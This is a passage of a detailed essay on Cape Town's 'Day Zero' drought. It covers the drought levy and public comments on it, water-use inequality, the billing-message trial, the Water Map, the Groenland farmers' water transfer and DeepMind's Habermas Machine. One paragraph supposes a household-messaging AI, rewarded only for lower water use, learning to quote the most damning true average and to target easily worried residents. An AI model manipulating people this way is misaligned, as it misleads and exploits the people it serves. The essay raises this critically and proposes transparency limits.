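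Leaks make this worse. A leak of three-quarters of a litre a minute uses up 350 litres in under eight hours. In GroundUp's *Poor service leads to illegal water connections*, a Du Noon resident describes people waking to find their allowance gone, and some households bypassed the devices to keep their water. Athlone News reported that protesters in Manenberg marched to demand that the city remove the devices, and asked for a plumber for each road.

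During the drought the city began installing up to 2,000 of the same devices a week in high-use households that ignored fines and tariff increases. Some people thought this was fairer because it singled out households by water use rather than income. But among households with a device, only rich ones could drill a borehole. The city later switched to discs that restrict the flow of water, but an opinion piece in Daily Maverick objected that these still put the city's finances in conflict with residents' right to water.

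### Who was using the water

Many critics saw little sense in rationing poor households while rich ones filled swimming pools. *Urban water crises driven by elites' unsustainable consumption* (Savelli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2023) models the water use of five social groups. In the model, an elite household uses 2,161 litres a day, a lower-income household 178 and a household in an informal settlement 41. The top two groups make up 13.7 percent of the population and use 51 percent of the water, most of it for gardens, pools and other amenities. The paper concludes that such consumption can worsen an urban water crisis at least as much as climate change or population growth.

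The city's bills show a gap of about two to one between the richest and poorest tenths, much smaller than the model's twelve to one. Part of the difference comes from how the groups are defined, because the model's elite is only 1.4 percent of households. The top tenth of households in the model average about 35 kl a month, close to the 29.7 kl that Abajian and colleagues found for the richest tenth.

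The model and the bills differ most on how much water poor households use. The model's lower-income households use about 5.4 kl a month, but the poorest tenth in the bills used 13.8 kl. One meter can serve several households, including people in backyard shacks, which may explain some of the gap. If each lower-income household used 13.8 kl and nothing else in the model changed, the top two groups' share of water use would fall from 51 to about 37 percent, still nearly three times their share of the population.

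The two studies also disagree about who cut back most. In the model, lower-income households roughly halved their use between January 2015 and July 2017, while the elite cut theirs by 37 percent. In the bills, which cover the harshest months of 2018 but leave out private water, the richest tenth cut by far the most. Regardless of the percentages, Savelli and colleagues point out that rich households could save by letting the lawn go brown, while poor ones had to save on washing and cooking.

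The best defence of the heavy users is that their high rates helped pay for other people's water, including, as Joubert and Ziervogel note, the free supply at public standpipes. That income gave the city a reason not to discourage heavy use too strongly, at least until the dams ran low.

Informal settlements can't have caused the shortage. By Joubert and Ziervogel's figures, they house about 14 percent of the city's people and use 4 percent of its water, while formal housing uses 66 percent. Even shutting every standpipe would have saved only that 4 percent. Ratepayers could still fairly say they were paying for water that others got free.

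It is easier to argue that the city overlooked these settlements. Around 180,000 households there were already collecting water from shared taps, as suburban residents feared they would have to after Day Zero. Koni Benson, a historian at the University of the Western Cape, makes this point in GroundUp's *Cape Town’s water crisis worsened by the rich, study finds*, and traces those conditions to 300 years of dispossession. Benson also objects to the city's use of averages, in which people who use very little water offset those who use the most.

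### Was bad planning the real injustice?

More than a fifth of the categorised comments blamed bad planning. On this view, the city had failed years earlier and the levy would make residents pay for its mistake. Des Palm, who helped set up the petition, told Table Talk that opposition parties had warned of shortages as early as 2011, while the mayor insisted that a well-run city would not run out of water. Objectors in Athlone News estimated that a desalination plant supplying 30 percent of the city's water would add less than 6 percent to consumers' costs over 20 years.

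The city had a strong reply. Its dams were 97 percent full in November 2014, and Joubert and Ziervogel describe what followed as a one-in-300-year drought that even experienced climatologists did not predict. The national government was responsible for bulk water supply, and many city officials say it stalled on restrictions and funding. New plants would also have cost money in every wet year. In UCT News' *Progressive new water strategy for Cape Town* (2019), Winter, who criticised the levy, counts it as a success that the city got through the crisis without large-scale investment in new supplies.

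Critics accused the city of delaying tougher measures, and its dependence on water sales was a plausible motive. The accusation looks weak for 2014 and much stronger for 2016. By November 2016, two successive winters had ended with the dams at 71 percent and then 60 percent, and the city was only banning hosepipes and sprinklers. It introduced a limit of 100 litres per person per day in June 2017.

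### What a tool could have found in the comments

The council met four days after comments closed. At a minute per comment, ten officials would have needed about a week to read the 24,558 that were uncategorised. An LLM could have sorted all 61,002 comments in time for the meeting. The city could soon have used it again, because its 2018/19 budget drew 50,400 comments, up from about 1,700 the year before (de Lille, 2018, *Budget 2018/19*). A year later, Winter wondered whether the city had the capacity to process thousands of comments on its new water strategy.

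Sorting more comments into the same categories would not have helped much, though. "Unfair and punitive" covers people who wanted no charge at all and people who would have accepted a different one. It can even hide a conflict within one comment. Manicom, a Tokai resident, defended the user-pays principle in a letter to a local newspaper, but also complained that the levy did not fall equally on all homeowners. Charging by use and charging everyone the same are different policies, and the council would have had to choose between them.

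The objections and proposals on record fit at least four positions:

| What people wanted | Where the view appears | What it left open to the council |
|---|---|---|
| No extra charge on residents | Objectors in Athlone News | Borrowing, spending cuts, national funds |
| A charge based on water use | Manicom, Steenkamp, the council report | Higher tariffs for heavy users |
| The same charge for everyone | The council report | A flat monthly fee |
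| A charge based on property value, within limits | The council report | A cap on the levy, or a fixed part in the water bill |

The three published percentages don't show how many people held each position, and even the existence of the last group was disputed. Camps Bay Ratepayers declared that none of the commenters' proposals involved a property tax. But BusinessLIVE's list of suggestions from the council report includes capping the levy for expensive properties and adding to water bills a fixed charge based on property value. A summary with links to the original comments would have settled this dispute quickly and answered Abrahams's complaint.

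A tool could also have shown what each option would cost households. A flat fee on all 707,800 households would have had to be about R48 a month to raise as much from homes as the levy. The average household liable for the levy would have paid R25 less a month, and about 243,600 exempt households would have paid R48 more. An AI mediator could then have asked people who called the levy unfair whether they thought the flat fee was fairer. Some would have said yes, and the council would have learned more about their objection than it could from the complaint alone.

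The Table View Residents' Association feared that the city would treat the entire petition as a single objection. Software could have reported both how many people wrote and how many distinct arguments they made, so the council didn't have to count 55,000 identical opinions either separately or as one. This would not have guaranteed a fairer outcome. If an accurate summary had shown that most commenters wanted to charge by use, it would have supported the tariff that the council adopted anyway, which meant heavy bills for large, poor households.

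### Who did not write, and who decided

Even if every comment came from a different household, fewer than 9 percent of the city's households took part. Households that would have owed nothing under the levy had little reason to write, but they had a lot at stake. Water revenue helps pay for free basic water and the standpipes, and de Lille warned that dropping the levy would mean deep cuts to important projects. A family with no water bill and no internet connection would not have appeared in the comments, so no tool could have found its views there. The city would have had to ask residents directly, ideally by drawing a random sample that included the settlements.

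The campaign skewed the response further, since about nine in ten comments came through a site that existed to oppose the levy. The comments still had value, because tens of thousands of people had taken the trouble to object, and Grant Haskin, an opposition councillor, called the response "democracy at work". But the commenters were not a cross-section of the city, so even a careful reading of their comments couldn't show what residents as a whole thought. Haskin also said that unknown attackers had tried to disable the site with some 45,000 messages from three internet addresses. That kind of flood is easy to spot, unlike one in which an AI system writes every message differently.

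No summary of the comments could have resolved the split in the governing party. The DA's executive had told its councillors how to vote by 16 January, the day after comments closed, so it can't have been waiting for the officials' analysis. It had surely noticed the size of the protest, and the council report recorded residents' threats to stop voting for the party. By then the DA was in open conflict with its own mayor, and the ANC had little reason to support a DA levy. A mediator might have drafted a capped levy that many commenters could accept, but passing it would have required councillors who were free to vote for it. The time to try mediation was November, before the city had decided to base the levy on property values and before the party had taken a position.

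## Public data and messages to households

Cape Town also tried to reduce water use with information, which costs little and doesn't require a political fight in the council. It started with leaflets in late 2015. By January 2018 it was publishing a weekly countdown to Day Zero and an online map that showed which homes were within the water limit.

### The message trial

Focus groups before the first leaflets suggested that residents at every income level generally didn't know how much water they used or how the tariff worked. Economists working with the city then tested whether telling them would help. *Behavioural nudges for water conservation in unequal settings* (Brick, De Martino and Visser, 2023) reports the results for more than 360,000 households. From November 2015 to April 2016, the city enclosed one of eight messages with the monthly bill. The researchers assigned the messages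 at random and kept a control group that got none, so any consistent difference in water use between the groups should come from the messages. The team describes what the messages contained in an account published by Environment for Development, a research network.

| Message | What the household received |
|---|---|
| Tips | Ways to save water, with the amount each would save |
| Tariff graph | A picture of the six tariff blocks, showing which one the household was in |
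| Financial gain | The same picture, with the money it would save by moving down a block |
| Financial loss | The same picture, with the money it would lose by not moving down |
| Social norm | A comparison with the average household in the neighbourhood |
| Intrinsic motivation | A request to support the city's campaign by using 10 percent less |
| Social recognition | The same request, with public recognition on the city's website for those who managed it |
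| Public good | An appeal to save as much as possible, for the sake of the shared supply |

All eight messages reduced water use slightly, with average savings from 0.6 percent for the tips to 1.3 percent for the social recognition and public good messages. These savings are in the usual range for such messages. Comparing households with their neighbours had cut water use by 4.8 percent in one American study and energy use by 0.7 percent in a German one.

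The social recognition message did best when the researchers tested the messages against each other. It made the same request as the intrinsic motivation message but added publicity, so the publicity probably made the difference. The website gave people credit for sacrifices their neighbours couldn't otherwise see, such as taking shorter showers. Not everyone wants that credit, and *Behavioural interventions for saving water*, a set of slides by Visser, Brick and colleagues (2017), lists a compulsory version of the message and one that let households opt out.

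Recognition worked especially well in the wealthiest fifth of households, where it cut water use by 2.3 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the public good message and 1.2 percent for the social norm message. For a household using 30 kl a month, 2.3 percent is about 23 litres a day. The Water Research Commission (2018) suggests that messages about money did less in richer households because water is such a small part of their budgets. Those messages did have some effect on households with low to middle incomes.

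The poorest households didn't respond to any of the messages. The researchers had hoped they might, because households with subsidised water have little reason to react to a tariff but could still react to an appeal. Perhaps these households had less water use to cut. IGC's *Water pricing in Cape Town* describes a project that ran from July 2025 to March 2026 and aimed to learn why low-income households also respond so little to price.

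The estimates shrank as the analysis went on. The July 2017 slides put the average saving at 2 to 3.5 percent and the effect of recognition on high-income households at 8 to 9 percent. An official who used those figures to plan the next summer's campaign would have expected far too much.

Brick, DeMartino and Visser (2019), in an earlier version of the same paper, estimated that the campaign saved enough water over the following two years to delay the crisis point by almost three weeks. That seems high. If all 360,000 households had used 30 kl a month, about the average for the richest tenth before the drought, and had saved 1.3 percent of it for two full years, the total would have been about 3.4 billion litres. *Cape Town's "Day Zero" water crisis* (Warner and Meissner, 2021) gives the city's use at the end of April 2018 as 555 million litres a day, so this would have lasted about six days.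 For the three-week estimate to hold, the savings must have grown a good deal after the messages stopped, or rain and other sources must have been replacing much of what the city took from the dams. Even six days would be a good return on leaflets that cost less than a cent per household.

### The dashboard and the Water Map

The Water Dashboard, on the city's website, gave weekly figures for dam levels and water use, along with the projected date of Day Zero. Leaving rain aside, the number of days left is the water stored above the 13.5 percent mark divided by the amount the dams lose each day. If the dams hold 60,000 million litres above the mark and lose 800 million a day, Day Zero is 75 days away. If people save enough to cut the loss to 600 million, it is 100 days away. Residents could see their combined savings push the date back, which gave them some evidence that others were saving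 too.

The same arithmetic makes the date unstable. According to a timeline in Matikinca, Ziervogel and Enqvist (2020), *Drought response impacts on household water use practices in Cape Town*, the date was 12 April as of 26 January 2018, 11 May as of 5 February and 15 July as of 2 March. Warner and Meissner object that naming a single day implied more precision than the forecast had.

The Water Map, launched in January 2018, was more personal. The economists had proposed a map of water savers in their 2017 slides, after seeing how well recognition worked. According to SAnews' *Cape Town launches map to track water usage* (2018), a dark green dot marked a house that had used less than 6,000 litres in the month, and a light green dot marked one that had used between 6,000 and 10,500. A grey dot meant that the city had only an estimate, or no information. Houses that had used more than 10,500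 litres got no dot, and neither did flats, because the map covered only free-standing houses.

About 200,000 homes were over the limit at the time, according to The Conversation, and the city dropped a plan to mark them in red. The city said it wanted to celebrate savers and motivate the rest. De Lille argued that heavy users often didn't know how much they used and were willing to change once approached. She also argued that the city couldn't police every household. The City of Cape Town's *Water Map Frequently Asked Questions* told residents not to shame their neighbours on social media and suggested leaving a polite note instead.

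But anyone who zoomed in could see a property's address and its level of water use. Critics called this a violation of privacy and feared it would divide neighbours and lead to harassment. VICE's *Cape Town Is Surveilling Residents to Shame Them Into Using Less Water* quotes the mayor's spokesperson, who said the potential savings outweighed any privacy issues at that stage of the crisis. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy expert, replied that checking on heavy users was the city's job, and that neighbours couldn't know whether somebody was using more water to care for a sick mother.

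Dropping the red dots was a smaller concession than it seemed, because a house with no dot still stands out on a street full of green ones. That house might have a leak, or the city's data might be wrong. The city pointed out that a 1 percent error rate across more than 600,000 properties would mean about 6,000 errors, and warned that it might not be able to investigate every reported error.

The dots also didn't reflect how many people lived in a house. Somebody living alone could use 197 litres a day, more than twice the personal limit of 87 litres, and still get a dark green dot. A household of five people who each kept to the limit would use about 13,200 litres a month and get no dot. The city acknowledged that large households had good reason to use more, but neighbours couldn't tell from the map which houses those were.

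Priya Reddy, the city's communications director, later said in an interview with Tng, in *How Cape Town avoided "Day Zero"*, that the map didn't identify individual houses. The city's list of questions contradicts this, since it explains to owners why their property might have no dot.

No study appears to have measured how much water the map saved. The economists who helped to develop it couldn't track its effect on households as they had with the leaflets, because the city launched it for everyone at once, leaving no control group. The launch also came a couple of weeks after the city started the Day Zero campaign and moved to Level 6 restrictions. Sinclair-Smith, Mosdell and colleagues (2018), who helped to make the map, describe it in *City of Cape Town's Water Map* as "innovative and somewhat controversial".

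The message trial is only indirect evidence for the map, because households earned recognition in the trial by using 10 percent less than before, and on the map by using little water. A household that had cut its use from 40 kl to 20 got nothing on the map, while a couple that had always used 5 kl got a dark green dot.

### Which measure did the work

*Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town's "Day Zero"* (Booysen, Visser and Burger, 2018) estimates that household water use fell from 540 litres a day in January 2015 to 280 in January 2018. The leaflets can explain very little of that 260-litre fall, since 1.3 percent of 540 is only 7 litres. Warning letters did better in March 2017, saving 3 percent among households that used more than 50 kl a month.

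To find out when people cut back, Booysen and colleagues used smart meters that recorded water use every minute in 16 Cape Town homes. They tested whether daily use changed abruptly around certain events, with this model:

Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3XT + e

Y is litres used per day, T is time in days, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the event, and e is random variation. The important terms are β2, the sudden change at the event, and β3, the change in the trend afterwards.

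They found no significant change in use on 3 September 2017, when Level 5 restrictions began, or on 31 January 2018, the day before the 50-litre limit. But around 11 October 2017, use fell by about 100 litres a day (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 163), and the trend turned downwards by a further 5 litres a day.

A week earlier the city had published its disaster plan, warning that Cape Town could run out of water by March, that residents would have to fetch water from collection points, and that soldiers and police would keep order. Metered water use did not drop significantly on the day of the announcement. It fell after a surge of alarming news stories, social media posts and online searches for terms such as "bottled water". On 25 October the provincial premier and the national water minister tried to calm people by saying that the city would probably not run out, and the decline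 stopped.

The Level 5 restrictions may have backfired. They kept the limit of 87 litres per person a day but added a cap of 20 kl a month for each property, probably to allow for large households. The city never explained the cap properly, and a family of four that had already cut its use to 10.5 kl a month could take it as permission to use nearly twice as much. In the 16 homes, use rose from 250 litres a day to more than 350 by early October, although more people would have been at home during a school holiday in that period.

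Sixteen homes are weak evidence about a whole city, especially since most were wealthy and all the owners had chosen to have the meters. Part of the sudden drop may have come from people going back to work and school, because the school holiday ended three days earlier, on 8 October. The researchers also compared hot-water use in 33 Cape Town homes and 54 homes in provinces that had no drought, which gives a partial check. The gap began to widen a week after the disaster plan, and by early November the Cape Town homes were using 21 litres a day less hot water than the others.

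Across the city as a whole, the estimated reduction in water use grew more steadily. It was 14.3 percent in September 2017, when the city was threatening to fit restriction devices, 17.2 percent in October, after the disaster plan, and 20.1 to 24.3 percent at the height of the crisis. The disaster plan came just before the sharpest turn in the smart-meter data, but the largest citywide savings came later, when the city combined the Day Zero warnings with lower water pressure, the 50-litre limit and much higher tariffs. The September figure suggests that any confusion over Level 5 did less harm across the city than in the 16 homes.

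Nobody can fully separate the effects of measures that overlapped like this. Visser and Brick, two of the economists who worked on the message trial, pointed out that water pressure was also falling, which slows the flow from a tap whether or not anyone has read the leaflet.

Matikinca and colleagues interviewed 20 residents of free-standing houses at the end of 2018. Fourteen had started flushing the toilet with used water. Most thought the restrictions were the main reason people saved water, and the Day Zero campaign was the main reason they were aware of the crisis. These views fit a psychological theory, used by Booysen and colleagues, that people respond to a threat when they believe it is real and know what they can do about it. The campaign convinced people of the threat, and the restrictions gave them a number of litres to aim for. If the two depended on each other in this way, their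 effects can't be measured separately.

### Was Day Zero a warning or a scare tactic?

The city chose the name "Day Zero" for its effect. CJR's *In Cape Town, journalists count the cost of 'Day Zero' water narrative* (2018) reports that in late 2017 officials hired Resolve Communications, a public relations company headed by a former national leader of the DA. The company warned that if "zero" meant empty dams, the shock would come too late for people to act, so the city set Day Zero at the point when the dams were 13.5 percent full. The city didn't hide this definition, but most of the people Matikinca and colleagues interviewed had thought Cape Town would run out of water completely. Reddy told Tng about worrying at first that the name would give this impression, because residents would still have been able to fetch water from communal points.

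On the whole, the Day Zero campaign informed people. The dams were low, the city did plan to shut off most taps, and people who might soon be queuing for 25 litres a day needed to know. Reddy says the campaign always explained that Day Zero would come only if people didn't save enough water. One resident told interviewers that it was a "scare tactic", but others said it had taught them about the drought and how to help. Warner and Meissner found that the campaign led to a lot of joking and solidarity, and not much panic. The journalists they spoke to dismissed the idea that the city had manipulated them.

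De Lille's speech of 18 January is harder to defend. According to the Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative, the mayor said that the city had reached "a point of no return" and that 60 percent of Capetonians were "callously" using more than 87 litres a day. Two days earlier, SAnews had reported the mayor as saying that about 54 percent of consumers were saving water. Both figures could be true only if they measured different things, such as people and households. The mayor also worked against the idea behind the Water Map by telling people who were saving water that they were in the minority.

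On 7 March, seven weeks after the "point of no return" warning, the DA's national leader, Mmusi Maimane, announced that Day Zero would not happen in 2018, provided that people kept saving water and the winter rain came. The rain had not come yet, and the headlines mostly left out the conditions. One household in Khayelitsha went back to its old habits as soon as it heard the news. CJR found the timing suspicious, since Maimane had just taken control of the drought response from the mayor during a power struggle in the party, and the Day Zero campaign was hurting tourism. A trade union federation had already called Day Zero a manufactured crisis, meant to prepare for privatising the water supply.

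Even a scrupulous warning has some of this problem. If people save enough water, the disaster doesn't happen, and they can't easily tell afterwards whether they prevented it or it was never likely. Warner and Meissner expect the sudden cancellation to make it much harder to win support in the next run of dry years. The city could have protected itself by publishing several dates, each tied to a level of water use, such as one for 600 MLD and another for 500. Anyone could then have checked that the date moved because people had saved water.

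### Fitting the message to the household

An LLM could write a different message to every household, but the trial suggests that better wording alone wouldn't save much water. On average, the best messages saved only 0.7 percentage points more than the worst, and even recognition saved just 2.3 percent among the richest fifth. Detailed information about water use may save more. Environment for Development describes a randomised trial at 105 schools in the Western Cape, where some schools got detailed feedback on their water use and others got a comparison with other schools. These measures cut water use by 15 to 26 percent. Households may save less, because a school where nobody has been watching the meter probably has more waste to cut.

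Many residents lacked a clear answer about the rules in 2017. A chatbot with the rules and the meter readings could have told a family of four that 10.5 kl was still their target under Level 5, and a household of eight that 21,200 litres a month was within the limit, even though the map showed no dot for them. It could also have detected water running at three in the morning and suggested checking for a leak. It could have done this in isiXhosa, Afrikaans or English, and shown officials within days that thousands of people were asking about the same confusing rule. But officials would have had to give it the right explanation first, because a chatbot relying only on the city's Level 5 announcement would have repeated the confusion to everyone who asked.

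Getting the data would also take time. Visser and colleagues spent three and a half years building relationships with the city, signing agreements and obtaining the billing records for their trial. Households without a meter would get only general advice. To reach more people, the city asked pastors and school principals to pass on its messages because, as Reddy told Tng, the government is not always the best voice for changing people's behaviour. Messages from a city chatbot would still come from the government, even if they were in fluent isiXhosa.

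Messages tailored to each household can also become manipulative without containing anything false. Suppose a household uses 14 kl a month. The average is 18 kl in its suburb, 15 kl among homes with the same number of people and 12 kl on its street. A system rewarded only for reducing water use would learn to quote whichever average made a household look worst, which here is the street average. The figure would be true, but the household would conclude that it was a heavy user when two of the three comparisons show the opposite. The system might also learn which residents worry most about what the neighbours think, and warn only them that people can see the map.

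One test is whether the city would be comfortable telling a household why it got a message. "You use more than other homes with four people" would be an acceptable reason, but "You seem to frighten easily" would not. A councillor could have applied this test to all eight leaflets in a few minutes. Nobody could do that for 360,000 different messages, so the city would have to set limits before sending any. For example, it could fix one comparison group for everybody and publish the instructions it gives the system and the data it lets the system use.

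## The farmers' water transfer of February 2018

Farms shared the dams with Cape Town, and in late January 2018 they were taking about as much water from them as the whole city. The next month, a group of fruit growers released about 10 billion litres to the city from their own dams. They had negotiated the release over several months, so it is a better test of what a mediator could do than anything the city did with prices or messages.

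### Who shares the dams

The Western Cape Water Supply System stores about 900 million cubic metres of water in six main dams. The national Department of Water and Sanitation runs the three largest, and the city runs the others. The department also sets how much water each user may take and how much to cut those allocations in a drought. The City of Cape Town's *Water Outlook 2018 Report* (2018) puts the city's share at about 64 percent, the farms' at 29 percent and other towns' at 7 percent. *No Trust in Miracles* (Monge, Leary and de Jong, 2019) gives 58, 26 and 6 percent because it includes water lost to evaporation and leaks in the total. The two sets of figures agree when those losses are excluded.

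In September 2016 the department ordered everyone to use 20 percent less. A year later it raised the cut to 40 percent for towns and 50 percent for farms, and in December 2017 it raised these to 45 and 60 percent. The March edition of the City of Cape Town's *Water Outlook 2018* (2018) gives the resulting volumes.

| User | Normal allocation, million cubic metres a year | Allocation in 2018 | Cut |
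|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 324 | 178 | 45% |
| Farms | 144 | 58 | 60% |
| Other towns | 23 | 13 | 43% |

Anton Rabe, who heads the fruit growers' body Hortgro, called the deeper cut for farms unfair in Engineering News' *Western Cape farmers call for easing of water restrictions*, and said some growers had already had their own Day Zero. The city would answer that farmers typically pay less for water because their supply is less certain. That is a reasonable answer to farm owners, but not to seasonal workers, who never got a discount in return for the risk. Mark New, a climate researcher at the University of Cape Town, told Eos that the drought cost about 30,000 seasonal jobs and killed about a quarter of orchards and vineyards. Farms also came slightly closer to their savings target than the city did to its own, with farms saving about 57 percent and the city 41 percent.

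### How the growers came to open their dams

The Groenland Water Users Association represents fruit growers around Elgin and Grabouw, in the Palmiet River catchment. The catchment got less rain than usual in 2017, but more than the city's did. The growers had also built dams with private money about 40 years earlier, and they had enough water for the season.

Stuart Maxwell, the association's chairman, describes the negotiations in FreshFruitPortal's *South African fruit growers donate water to Cape Town*. The negotiations began in late October 2017, when the authorities were considering a deep blanket cut to farm water. A working group of growers argued that their valley was different. They said that with a cut of only 10 percent, they could maintain output and jobs and still send the city 40 million cubic metres over a year. The authorities accepted, but said they needed 10 million cubic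 metres in February. The city's year-end report lists only the February transfer.

By Maxwell's account, the transfer that news reports called a donation was closer to a trade, in which the growers gave up some water and avoided a much larger cut. That is one side's version, but it would explain why the talks started when they did.

The association then had to win over its members and get permission from the city and the national department, which licenses the use and movement of water. According to Engineering News' *Fruit farmers opening sluices for Cape Town*, this took "marathon consultations". The department arranged for the water to travel through a hydroelectric scheme owned by Eskom, the national power company. On 6 February the growers began releasing water into the Palmiet River. It flowed to the Kogelberg dam, where pumps lifted it to a higher reservoir, and from there it ran into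 Steenbras Upper, one of the city's dams. The growers spread the release over several weeks because, as the association's chief executive explained in SABC News' *GWU to donate water in W. Cape amid drought woes*, the pumps couldn't handle 10 million cubic metres at once.

They had no guarantee that the winter rain would refill their dams. A Hortgro spokesperson called the release "a leap of faith".

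### Eighteen days of water

Before the release, the growers talked about releasing 7 to 10 million cubic metres. By early March they had released 10 million, according to ShowMe's *Cape Water and Dams Report* (2018). That is 10 billion litres, or about 18 days' supply for a city using 550 million litres a day. *'Day Zero' water run-out delayed as water donations pour in* (SABC News and Longman, 2018) reported about one billion litres, which would have lasted less than two days. The city expected to lose about a fifth of the water on the way, and about 7 million cubic metres reached Steenbras, according to its year-end report, enough for 13 days.

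Officials gave different explanations for why Day Zero was postponed. On 5 February, the day before the growers opened their sluices, the city moved the date from 16 April to 11 May. Engineering News' *Cape Town's Day Zero could be moved out to May* attributes this to farms, many of which had used up their allocations. On 20 February the city moved the date again, from 4 June to 9 July. TimesLIVE's *Zero chill, but deputy mayor says water-saving efforts must continue* (2018) reports that deputy mayor Ian Neilson credited the Groenland water and lower use in the city. Two days later Helen Zille, the provincial premier, told Capetonians that their efforts had been pivotal.

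The drop in farm use probably mattered most. In late January the farms were drawing about as much as the city, which was using between 500 and 600 MLD. By 22 March the department had stopped releases to irrigators who had reached their limit, and farms were drawing less than a twentieth of what the city did, so their use must have fallen by roughly 500 MLD. The Groenland transfer brought in about 120 MLD averaged over two months, and the city's use fell by at most 100 MLD. Households had made most of their savings earlier, and without those savings the dams would have been much nearer to 13.5 percent by January.

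The city's method also exaggerated the effect of the transfer on the date. SAnews reports that the city assumed the previous fortnight's trend in dam levels would continue. The calculation therefore treated a few weeks of extra water as if it would keep flowing for months. Suppose the dams are 10 percentage points above the Day Zero mark and falling by 0.5 points a week, so that Day Zero is 20 weeks away. If a temporary transfer is adding 0.2 points a week, the dams would fall by 0.7 points a week without it, and Day Zero would be 14 weeks away. The transfer seems to delay Day Zero by nearly six weeks. But 7 million cubic metres is only 0.8 percent of the dams' capacity, which is less than two weeks' water at either rate. Neilson did warn that the date could move back into June once the transfer ended.

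The city would have avoided Day Zero even without the growers' water. The dams reached their lowest point, about 20 percent full, at the end of April. Without the Groenland water they would have fallen to about 19 percent. But nobody could have known that in February, and the water was valuable as insurance in case the winter rains came late.

### Why both sides could gain

The growers could give up the water because it was worth much less to them that season than to the city. Economists call the benefit of such an exchange a gain from trade.

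Suppose the growers will need the water only if the next winter is dry, and they think the chance of that is one in five. If it is dry, they will lose R20 worth of fruit for each kilolitre they gave up. The expected cost of giving up the water is R4 per kilolitre, or R40 million for 10 million kilolitres.

The city's usual dam water costs about R5.20 per kilolitre. Monge and colleagues report that desalination costs eight times as much as surface water, which puts desalinated water at about R42 per kilolitre. If the 7 million kilolitres that arrive save the city from buying desalinated water, they are worth about R294 million to it, and the two sides together are R254 million better off. Any payment between R40 million and R294 million would benefit both.

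The growers' figures are invented, and the city couldn't have desalinated that much water in time. But even if the water were worth only half as much to the city, the joint gain would still be over R100 million. If the growers gave the water away, they would lose R40 million, unless avoiding the blanket cut were worth at least that much to them.

A blanket cut would not have produced this gain. It would have damaged orchards in a valley that had water, and the saved water would have stayed in the growers' own dams until someone arranged to move it.

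### What this deal had that others lacked

The city could negotiate with one association instead of hundreds of growers, and the association could speak for its members and keep its promise by opening a sluice. In this it resembled the irrigation groups that Ostrom studied. Nobody could make such a promise for four million residents. Both sides could also measure the water as it left one dam and arrived in another. The river, pumps and canal needed to move it were already there. Growers at nearby Villiersdorp, who rely on the Theewaterskloof Dam, were "in dire need of water", Maxwell says in Social TV's *Massive water donation from growers help delay Day Zero*. But their network has no connection to Groenland's.

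Trust between individuals also helped. The Cities Support Programme's *What the Cape Town Drought Taught Us* (2018), which draws on interviews with people involved in the drought response, credits the transfer to long-standing personal relationships between people at different levels of government.

Those levels often worked badly together. In the University of Cape Town's *Key lessons from Cape Town drought* (2019), Gina Ziervogel concludes that breakdowns between city, province and national government made the crisis worse. The ANC ran the national government, while its rival the DA ran the city and the province. Joubert and Ziervogel report rumours that the ANC had held back new water projects to hurt the DA, although many people in the city administration blamed the problems on incompetence.

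Zille made the province's case in a speech that February, summarised in the Western Cape Government's *Premier Helen Zille delivers the State of the Province Address 2018* (2018). Zille said the national department had no money for new supplies and had taken two years just to appoint consultants for a scheme to bring more river water into the Voëlvlei Dam. Zille complained that the scheme would have supplied 230 billion litres a year, but the city's own report gives 23 billion, so this figure too was ten times too high. The scheme was not due until the winter of 2018, too late to affect Day Zero that summer. The national department, for its part, formally warned the city that it was missing its 45 percent target.

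The city government was also divided. Its engineers thought cutting demand was the only realistic option, while the mayor wanted new sources of water that didn't depend on rain. Bronwyn Nortje, a consultant whom the city hired to work on its messaging, told Monge and colleagues of an "unbelievably antagonistic environment" with very little trust between departments. The water department's head wrote a detailed public report on the supply, but the mayor had it removed from the city's website. This left outsiders who might have helped with less information.

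These failures may have lost far more water than the growers supplied. A preliminary analysis in the city's year-end report estimates that the dams could have been about 55 percent full at the end of winter 2017, instead of 38 percent, if everyone had followed the existing allocations and rules and run the system as well as possible. The difference is about 150 million cubic metres, some twenty times what reached Steenbras. The city calls the estimate theoretical and doubts that anyone could have reached that level in practice, but even a tenth of the difference would have been twice the Groenland transfer.

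### Finding the trade earlier

By the end of September 2017, the growers knew roughly how much rain they had received, and the city knew that its dams were low. The talks began a month later, and the first water reached Steenbras in mid-February. An AI mediator could have shortened the search by asking every association of water users in the region how much water it had stored, how little its members could manage with and what they would want in return. It could then have matched the answers against a map of rivers, pumps and canals and proposed trades. An LLM could hold dozens of these conversations in a week, and the matching is simple enough for ordinary software.

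An earlier start would not necessarily have produced more water from Groenland. In September the growers had a whole summer of irrigation ahead and might have offered less. But both sides would have had more time to look for other deals, including ones that neither would think of alone. For example, once Groenland's water was in Steenbras, the city could have drawn less from Theewaterskloof and left some of that water for the growers at Villiersdorp. Leaving all 7 million cubic metres would have raised the farms' restricted allocation by 12 percent. The city would have gained that much less water, so the Villiersdorp growers would have needed to offer it something in return, such as money or a claim on their water in a later year.

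Honest answers would have been harder to get, because an association that admits to having spare water risks losing it to the department. Maxwell's growers made their offer only when they faced a blanket cut, and they would have had little reason to confide in a mediator that passed their answers to the department. Even if the mediator had kept their answers confidential, the department would have had to license the transfer and Eskom would have had to run the pumps.

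A mediator could also have suggested better terms for the growers, who took on nearly all the risk of a dry winter. The city could have agreed in the spring to pay them a small fee for the right to call on their water in February, and to compensate them if the winter rain did not refill their dams.

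## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts common positions

Unlike the Groenland growers, the households that sent Cape Town 61,002 comments on the drought charge had no association to speak for them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system for this kind of problem. It takes what people write separately and drafts a statement they might all accept. The researchers call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

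### From opinions to a statement

The members of a group, usually five people, first get the same question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Without talking to each other, they each have five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their opinion and the reasons for it. Some human mediators also meet each party alone, in what they call a caucus, before proposing anything.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. One LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, much smaller LLM predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member has written. The machine treats these predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winning statement. It repeats the process until it has several winners to show the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and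 the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the number as four.

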